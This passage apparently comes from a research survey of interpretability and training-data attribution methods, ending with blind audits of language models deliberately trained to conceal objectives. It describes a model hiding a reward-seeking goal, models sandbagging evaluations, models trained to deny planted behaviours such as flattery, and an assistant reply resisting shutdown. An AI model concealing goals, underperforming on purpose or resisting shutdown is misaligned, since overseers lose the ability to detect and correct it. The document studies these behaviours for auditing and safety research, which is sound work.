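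The search still needed labels, because Ferrando and colleagues sorted the entities first and then looked for features that matched the sorting. The SAE supplied a list of candidate directions, learned without any information about entities or refusal. Random features are a suitable control for testing whether the direction matters, but not for testing whether an SAE was needed to find it. The difference between the mean activations for known and unknown names might have given a similar direction.

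The researchers also looked for a feature that would predict mistakes, this time with an SAE trained on a chat model. The best one distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on reports of undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. An SAE can reveal this kind of connection, but a probe would probably miss it because people would be unlikely to include fire reports in a labelled dataset about hallucination.

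### Do SAEs find the model's own features?

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a serious weakness for a developer looking for an unexpected fault, which may be rare.

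Real models have no answer key, so the researchers used partly random SAEs as a comparison. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They trained the SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and summarised the results on four standard measures:

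| Measure | What it tests | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How much of the variance in the activations the SAE reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | Whether a feature's label predicts where it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Whether single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | Whether changing features alters one attribute and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

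The soft-frozen version can still learn a good deal from its random start, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. Even so, an SAE can evidently score well on all four measures without finding the features the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) raised a related concern by applying SAEs to networks whose own weights were random.

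Another problem is that repeating the training gives different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens of activations. They paired the features of each smaller run one-to-one with those of the largest run and counted the pairs that matched closely. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million, yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens was already nearly as good at reconstruction. These figures compare small runs with a large one, so they do not show how well two large runs would agree. But the paper also cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different features. However, other studies it cites found that the features that change between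 seeds contribute little to reconstruction, and that the overall space the features cover stays similar.

Linear probes can have a practical advantage over SAEs when a developer can already name a property and label examples of it. A probe can use the whole activation, whereas a classifier built on SAE features loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Korznikov and colleagues list several studies in which SAEs generalised poorly to new tasks or performed badly in practical applications.

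Defenders of SAEs reply that this is the wrong comparison, because SAEs are meant to help researchers form hypotheses about properties that nobody has named yet. On this view, it matters little that another SAE would have divided the activations differently, as long as the direction researchers find passes a causal test. The entity features did so, and researchers also used SAEs to find the "persona" features that have been linked to emergent misalignment. This argument answers the complaint about reproducibility well, but it is weaker against the artificial-data experiment, because an SAE can't help researchers find a rare feature that is missing from its dictionary, and a developer has no way of knowing that the feature is missing.

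### The logit lens

SAE features need labels because they are only directions. The logit lens gives words immediately. It applies the model's output matrix, $W_U$, to the residual stream at an earlier layer instead of the last one:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_\ell)$$

As before, the formula leaves out layer normalisation. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a middle layer might give "Texas" a high probability even though the model answers "Austin". The method needs no training, so anyone with the weights of a base model can use it. It is also a fixed calculation, so its output cannot include invented explanations. The results can still be misleading, because earlier layers may store information in a form that the output matrix was never trained to decode. A variant called the tuned lens reduces this problem by learning a separate correction for each layer.

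The main limitation of the logit lens is that it can only list single tokens, and no single token expresses an idea like "the user is probably not a native speaker". To get descriptions like that, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The prompt contains a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds one activation v from the original model to the residual stream h at each placeholder:

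$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The formula gives the added activation, v, the same length as h. If v has length 200 and h has length 10, the program shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. Activations from different layers are therefore comparable in size when the program adds them.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about hidden instructions given to an assistant, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, which requires no labels. Training took 10 H100 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B.

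Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models they had fine-tuned on information that never appeared in the prompt. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, a method based on the logit lens. In another test, models had learned six facts about each of 100 invented people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, oracles for the open models answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent before oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The open models answered over 80 percent of such questions correctly when asked directly, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned.

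These tests are unusual because they rule out a simpler explanation called text inversion. An activation contains a lot of information about the prompt, so a reader could reconstruct the prompt and answer from the text alone, without learning anything about how the model processed that text.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested LatentQA, the question-answering method from which activation oracles developed, on questions such as which currency a country has. A reader trained on activations from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64 percent, the same as that Llama model given only the text and the question. For Ministral 8B, the model with only the text did better, at 68 percent against 61 for the reader. In further experiments, when the reader knew facts that the target model did not, it often answered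 from its own knowledge. A correct answer from such a reader may therefore reveal nothing about the target model.

Oracles also answer when they lack the information to do so. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed wrong without showing doubt, since they had not been trained to express uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026), the confidence scores that four oracles gave their own answers were uninformative. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 sampled answers was the best guide to reliability.

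Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found the same approach useful on the secret-word task. Without a filter, the oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time. When they kept only cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 percent of the answers were right, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained. They also improved the training questions, which made the oracle less vague and less prone to invention. However, oracles given additional training on narrow tasks never beat simple linear probes. This fits the pattern for SAEs, where a more precise question gives researchers less reason to use anything more complex than a probe.

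Some reported failures of oracles come from how researchers score them. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle answered "No" to nearly everything, so its accuracy was 50 percent. But Bauer and colleagues found that the probability it assigned to "Yes" was usually higher on the sycophantic examples, with an AUROC of 0.83.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can answer only the questions that someone asks it, and a question can itself suggest an answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs at Anthropic for several Claude models. The design resembles an SAE, with English text in place of the list of active features. One language model, the verbaliser, reads an activation h and writes a few short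 paragraphs, z. Another, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but copies alone produce nonsense because they have never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many text fragments and asked it to describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They fine-tuned the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this training, the NLA typically explained 30–40 percent of the variance in the activations. They then used reinforcement learning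 to reward the verbaliser for text that helped the reconstructor, which raised the figure to 60–80 percent.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later reply in, and rarely any other foreign language. This led the researchers to suspect faulty fine-tuning data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Without the descriptions,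 they would have had little reason to train a probe for whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the reconstructor to test descriptions causally. Opus 4.6 normally ended a rhyming couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, then converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and it produced the new rhyme in about half of the attempts. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, NLAs also helped an AI agent identify a hidden motive, while SAE features revealed only individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

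### How an NLA invents details

Many of the specific claims in these descriptions are false. For example, when given a text about Korean history, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a historical source that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

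Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split each description into single claims and compare them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three different names, all wrong. A different language model, shown only the descriptions, could still answer classification questions about the texts with 79 to 86 percent accuracy. Some of the unsupported claims may describe what the model expected to come next, which the source text could not confirm, but this would not explain the invented names.

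False details survive because the reward depends only on whether the text helps the reconstructor, and the name of a king from the right dynasty can help even if the passage never mentions him. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so they expected training to make false claims less common, but the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain why their results differ, but neither saw false claims become less common, as they should have if the reward favoured the truth.

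*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Zhang and Turner started a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B on entirely implausible statements. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA, but 99.3 percent of its statements were still implausible. Evidently, the verbaliser and reconstructor can share a code whose literal meaning is wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should judge each claim separately instead of relying on the whole description's reconstruction score.

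The reward can also fail to credit useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly places it on the horizontal axis. Left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor can do no better than it would without the description, and the verbaliser earns no reward. Lek and colleagues changed the task so that the reconstructor had to remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation. The same description helps with this task because it rules out up and down. NLAs trained this way remained about as informative, and their false claims grew less.

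### Reading a base model

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from instruction-tuned models. The paper sometimes calls these models "base", meaning only that they had not yet received the experiment's own fine-tuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs on Claude models that had undergone at least some post-training. They mention that the NLAs also seemed to work on the pretrained model but say they did not study this carefully.

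A reader that works on a base model may still be hard to trust. When Li and colleagues had Ministral read activations from Llama, it answered no more than 20 percent of questions correctly in any category, so the reader probably has to come from the same model family. A reader made from the finished assistant would meet that requirement, but it would also retain what the assistant learned in post-training and might attribute that knowledge to the base model. Fine-tuning a copy of the base model as the reader would reduce this risk, although the training examples could still introduce an assistant's way of describing things. For example, an NLA's starting descriptions come from Claude.

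NLAs may be more useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them, without retraining, to lightly fine-tuned copies of the models they were built for, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. The study then gave the NLAs the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. For most models with a secret word, the description of this difference contained the word. On models with emergent misalignment, the NLAs did better than a method without access to the model's internals, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

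## Which training data lie behind a behaviour?

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. The tools described so far can find a feature or a circuit in a base model, but they cannot show which data it came from. A developer who knows the source can change the data for the next training run. The simplest methods search the training text for copies of the model's output. Others use gradients to estimate how each example changed the model, so they can find sources that share no wording with the output. These estimates are often inaccurate, and the surest way to check one is to remove the suspected examples and retrain the model.

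### Attribution to words in the prompt

"Attribution" can also mean finding which words in a prompt led to an output. The simplest method takes the gradient of the output's score with respect to each word's embedding. A large gradient means a small change to the embedding would change the score a lot.

This fails when a word's effect has levelled off. Suppose a score F rises in step with an input x until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input produced the whole score. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline x′ to the real input:

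$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The attribution is 2 × 0.5, or 1, which is the full score. But the result depends on the baseline, and text has no obviously neutral one. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also point out that such methods highlight the words that matter without explaining what the model takes from them. The methods also can't explain how the model learned to react to those words.

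### Searching for exact copies

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that finds passages of a model's output in its training data, even when that data runs to trillions of tokens. The system uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that begins there. A program can look up a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

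OLMoTrace takes each word in the output and finds the longest run of tokens starting there that appears verbatim in the training data. It trims matches that cut a word in half and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then ranks the matching documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model's short biography of Celine Dion contained several copied runs, such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

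The search can also cover post-training data. In a story that a model wrote in Chinese, one sentence matched the pretraining text and another matched the instruction-tuning data. Such matches help a developer work out whether a phrase entered the model before or after fine-tuning.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that any particular document caused the output, since thousands of documents may contain the same phrase. Small edits can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For fragments longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source, because each new name broke the match. When a model translates a sentence or reasons through a problem, there may be no copied passage to find.

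### TracIn

Gradient-based methods start from what happens in a single training step. Suppose a model has weights $\theta_t$ and trains on an example z with learning rate η. Its new weights are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Now take a test example z′, which can be any output that a researcher wants to explain. If the step is small, the loss on z′ changes by approximately its gradient times the change in the weights:

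$$L(z', \theta_{t+1}) - L(z', \theta_t) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(z', \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss gradient is (1, 2) for the training example z and (3, −1) for the test example. One gradient step on z changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.2). The change in the first weight lowers the test loss by 0.3, and the change in the second raises it by 0.2. The test loss is therefore predicted to fall by 0.1, so training on z makes the test output slightly more likely.

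TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), adds up these predicted falls over the course of training. Recomputing every step would be too slow, so the practical version uses a set C of saved checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t \in C} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z', \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

The derivation assumes that the model trains on one example at a time with plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. A few unusual examples also have very large gradients, so they score highly for almost any output. A common remedy, described in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), is to scale every gradient to the same length before multiplying.

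### Influence functions and the curvature matrix

Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate how the finished model would differ if one training example had counted slightly more. The influence of example z on a measured quantity f, such as the loss on a test output, is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Multiplying this by 1/N gives the predicted effect of adding one more copy of z to a training set of N examples. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction around the final weights. Its inverse turns the example's gradient into a predicted shift in those weights. One example can barely move the weights in directions where the loss curves steeply, because doing so would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training data, but it can move them much further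 in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

Accounting for curvature can reverse a conclusion. In the two-weight model, suppose the curvature is 2 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying the training gradient (1, 2) by the inverse curvature gives (0.5, 4). The dot product with the test gradient (3, −1) is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, so the influence on the test loss is +2.5. The single training step lowered the test loss, but the influence function predicts that giving the example more weight would raise it, because the second weight's lower curvature lets it move further.

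Language models do not fully meet the assumptions of this theory, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and H may have no inverse. Researchers therefore replace H with a related matrix G, which never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction to guarantee an inverse. The resulting estimate describes how the weights would shift if they also had to stay close to their trained values and keep the model's other predictions much the same.

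The matrix is also enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of G has a trillion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC then measures the curvature along the million directions that these matrices define, which corrects some of the error from replacing one matrix with two. It stores about three million numbers for this layer, and the result is easy to invert.

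### Findings in pretrained models

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they used a reply from a fine-tuned assistant that refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it would like to continue existing. They measured which pretraining passages made this reply more likely in the pretrained models. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

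"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" concluded that when models role-play, they mostly imitate similar behaviour in the training text rather than plan in a sophisticated way. It also found that many training passages influenced a typical output, so such outputs did not come from memorising a handful of passages. A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer.

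These results are suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and left the attention weights out of the calculation. They also caution that influence functions are often a poor match for the effects of retraining.

In a later study, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. For 5,415 facts, they ranked every passage in the corpus with TrackStar, a gradient-based method, and with ordinary search tools. They checked whether the top ten passages included one that stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of these passages and measured how much the probability of the answer rose.

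| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The search tools were better at finding passages that stated a fact, but TrackStar's passages had a much larger effect on the model. Many of TrackStar's passages seemed to support a guess. For instance, the model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", and TrackStar's top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed the city from the name.

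Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers and found passages supporting 28.5 percent of them, often because the answer was a valid alternative, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer, which again suggests guesswork. When the model classed the French word "Présent" as English, one of the top passages was a website notice repeating "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages". The notice may have made the model more likely to answer "English" to questions about language, but it may also have ranked highly just because it repeats the word.

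### Attribution to a concept

A single output is a poor stand-in for a trait like sycophancy, because the ranking may depend on the topic or wording of that output. Kowal and colleagues address this with Concept Influence, which traces the source of an internal direction instead. In the influence formula, they replace the loss on a test output with

$$f(\theta) = v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}}, \theta)$$

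Here, a is the model's activation on a test prompt, and v is a direction for the trait, such as a persona vector or a sparse autoencoder feature. A positive influence means the training example strengthened the trait.

Researchers tested Concept Influence on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the instruction-tuned models from earlier research on persona vectors. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or faulty mathematics. They then ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, trained again and had a language model rate how "evil" the answers were. For Qwen, Concept Influence separated out the harmful examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while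 training on only the most influential examples gave roughly ten times that score.

The methods also found different kinds of training examples. One fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, mentioning identity checks and privacy in passing. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential examples by sparse autoencoder features, the groups from influence functions concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while those from Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

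However, the method is no faster than influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. A shortcut that only multiplies each example's activation by v took 57 seconds. It often worked about as well but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the examples did not resemble the trait. The shortcut needs only the model before fine-tuning, so developers can also use it to screen a dataset in advance.

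In their one experiment on a base model, Qwen2-7B, Kowal and colleagues ranked the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data. They chose this older model because the base version of Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well. Nobody has yet shown that Concept Influence can trace a trait to its source in a full pretraining corpus.

### Sources of error

These methods are much less accurate when many documents repeat the same fact, as they often do in pretraining corpora. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. When each fact appeared in one document, EK-FAC found that document 70 percent of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, EK-FAC found only 45 percent of them. TRAK, another gradient-based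 method, fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent.

Part of the cause lies in the loss. If the model gives a token a probability of p, the gradient of the usual training loss is

$$\nabla L = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{odds}}, \qquad L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A finished model often assigns a probability near 1 to the token that states the fact. At p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth, while it only halves the gradient of an incidental word with a probability of 0.5, so the incidental words outweigh the evidence. When Yu and colleagues used $L_{\text{odds}}$ and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. BM25 also did well on their tests, but the invented facts contained distinctive words that it could match, and a trait such as sycophancy has no such words.

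TracIn and related methods have an additional source of error, because they assume plain gradient descent while most developers use the AdamW optimizer. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared estimated influence with the true effect of skipping an example and rerunning the rest of training. For GPT-2, which they trained further on Wikipedia text, the rank correlation was 0.37 when they assumed plain gradient descent and 0.73 when they modelled AdamW correctly. For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned at the highest learning rate they used for that model, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.28. The error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps that remained after the example. Pretraining runs are long, so estimates for early examples are probably among the least reliable.

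A training example's influence can also vary between runs if a developer shuffles the same data differently or starts from different random weights. TRAK averages over several trained models to reduce this variation, but developers can rarely afford to pretrain a large model more than once.

### Computing cost and closed corpora

Searching a whole corpus requires computing a gradient for every passage, which Grosse and colleagues estimate would take as much compute as pretraining. To reduce this, they used BM25-style filtering to select 10,000 candidates for each output, but this misses sources that share few words with the output. Alternatively, they compressed the gradients of many test outputs and compared them all with each training passage in one pass. TrackStar instead compresses the training gradients and stores them for reuse. For C4, this took 87 terabytes, and C4 is small by current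 standards. OLMo 2's pretraining, for example, used 25 times as many tokens.

An attribution method that works on a small collection of text may fail on a large one. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with 300 distracting sentences per fact, it scored 0.401 for ranking a supporting sentence near the top, where 1 is perfect. With 19.6 million sentences to search, it scored 0.001. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses checkpoints from an existing run instead of retraining, but outsiders can do this only if the developer has released those checkpoints.

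Outsiders have neither the checkpoints nor the training data for most commercial models. If they have the weights, they can still calculate the influence of a public document, because the formula estimates the effect of adding any text to the training data. A high score would mean that such a document could encourage the behaviour, but it would not show that the developer had used it. Full tracing is therefore mostly limited to developers studying their own models and researchers studying open models such as Pythia and OLMo.

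### Removing a suspected source and retraining

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a good example of a removal test. They trained five models with about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 points of grammar. One was the preference for "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" over the same sentence ending in "herself". To test whether models learn such rules partly from sentences that do not contain the construction, they set aside the sentences that do and used influence functions to select the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

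Next they removed these sentences and trained new models with the same starting weights and data order. For comparison, they trained other models after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary instead. They tested grammar on sentence pairs that they had not used for the ranking. For every point of grammar in all five models, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, by 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy on the targeted point of grammar fell by a median of 11.4 percentage points, while accuracy on the others fell by only 0.3. If every score had dropped, the sentences might simply have been good training data in general.

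For larger models, researchers can repeat only part of the training. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), Chen, Luo and Pan did this for induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. They used Pythia base models with 14 to 160 million parameters and restricted the influence calculation to each head's own weights. The most influential samples were repetitive text such as XML, LaTeX and database records. When they repeated the period of training in which the heads form but left out these samples, which made up at most a tenth of the data, the heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating the samples made the heads form sooner, while changing the same number of random samples had almost no effect. They also traced heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but lacked the resources to retrain those models.

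Even in the small models, the heads eventually became about as strong without the influential samples as with them. Removing the strongest sources of an unwanted behaviour may likewise only delay it, if weaker sources can teach the same thing. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports a similar pattern in image models. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues removed the 10,000 images that contributed most to a concept and retrained, but the concept still appeared in the same part of the network. A developer who sees no change after removing a suspected source therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the attribution was wrong or the remaining data taught the same behaviour.

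*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples with the most influence on a model so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. It argues that attribution is most useful for explaining why those examples mattered, which a developer needs to know before changing the data mix.

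## Do these tools find faults that ordinary testing misses?

Researchers usually test whether a tool can find faults by planting one in a model, because otherwise they wouldn't know the right answer. In audits of such models, interpretability tools have found faults that simple prompting missed, but the best prompting methods have outperformed these tools. Nearly all of these audits used instruction-tuned models. The closest evidence for base models concerns backdoors, which are faults that only a particular trigger activates and that an attacker can plant through the pretraining data.

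### How a blind audit works

Researchers call a model with a planted fault a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. In a blind audit, one team trains such a model and confirms that it shows the fault. Other teams then search for the fault without knowing what it is. Some teams may be limited to chatting with the model, while others can also examine its weights or training data. A judge compares each team's conclusions with the planted fault.

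A person can audit a given model this way only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which could run many times with different tools.

A tool is useful only if it reveals more than the auditor could have learned by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, express this as a limit on accuracy. Suppose an auditor has a record D of a model's past answers and an explanation V that the model gave for them, and must predict its answer Y to a new question X. Adding a tool's output W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

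$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information W adds about Y beyond what the auditor could already work out. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the tool cannot help. A fair test therefore compares each tool with good prompting rather than with guesswork.

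### The 2025 audit of a hidden objective

The best-known blind audit is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that rate answers during RLHF, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) contributed to this success. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active SAE features. But the audit also used methods that need no access to activations. In one, the model wrote the user's next message instead of the assistant's, which can reveal things it has learned not to disclose as the assistant. The result shows that SAEs can help people find a concealed objective, but one model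 and four teams are too few to show that the SAEs were necessary.

Prompting also failed in a blind audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors using only prompting could not identify the models that deliberately performed badly on tests of their abilities.

### Internal tools compared with prompting

*AuditBench* made the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to admit it. Half of them learned to imitate suitable answers, while the rest received a stricter form of training, called KTO, which also penalised admissions.

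The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text without the chat format | 58.0% |
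| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The auditor supplies the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction that separates honest answers from dishonest ones | 22.3% |

Text completion, user sampling and prefilling used a wide variety of prompts written by another language model. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, all three tools scored about 35 percent, no better than ordinary chat. Much of their benefit therefore came from trying many different prompts.

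The internal tools were activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had not received the stricter training, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stricter training. Honesty steering did the most harm, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time investigating those false admissions.

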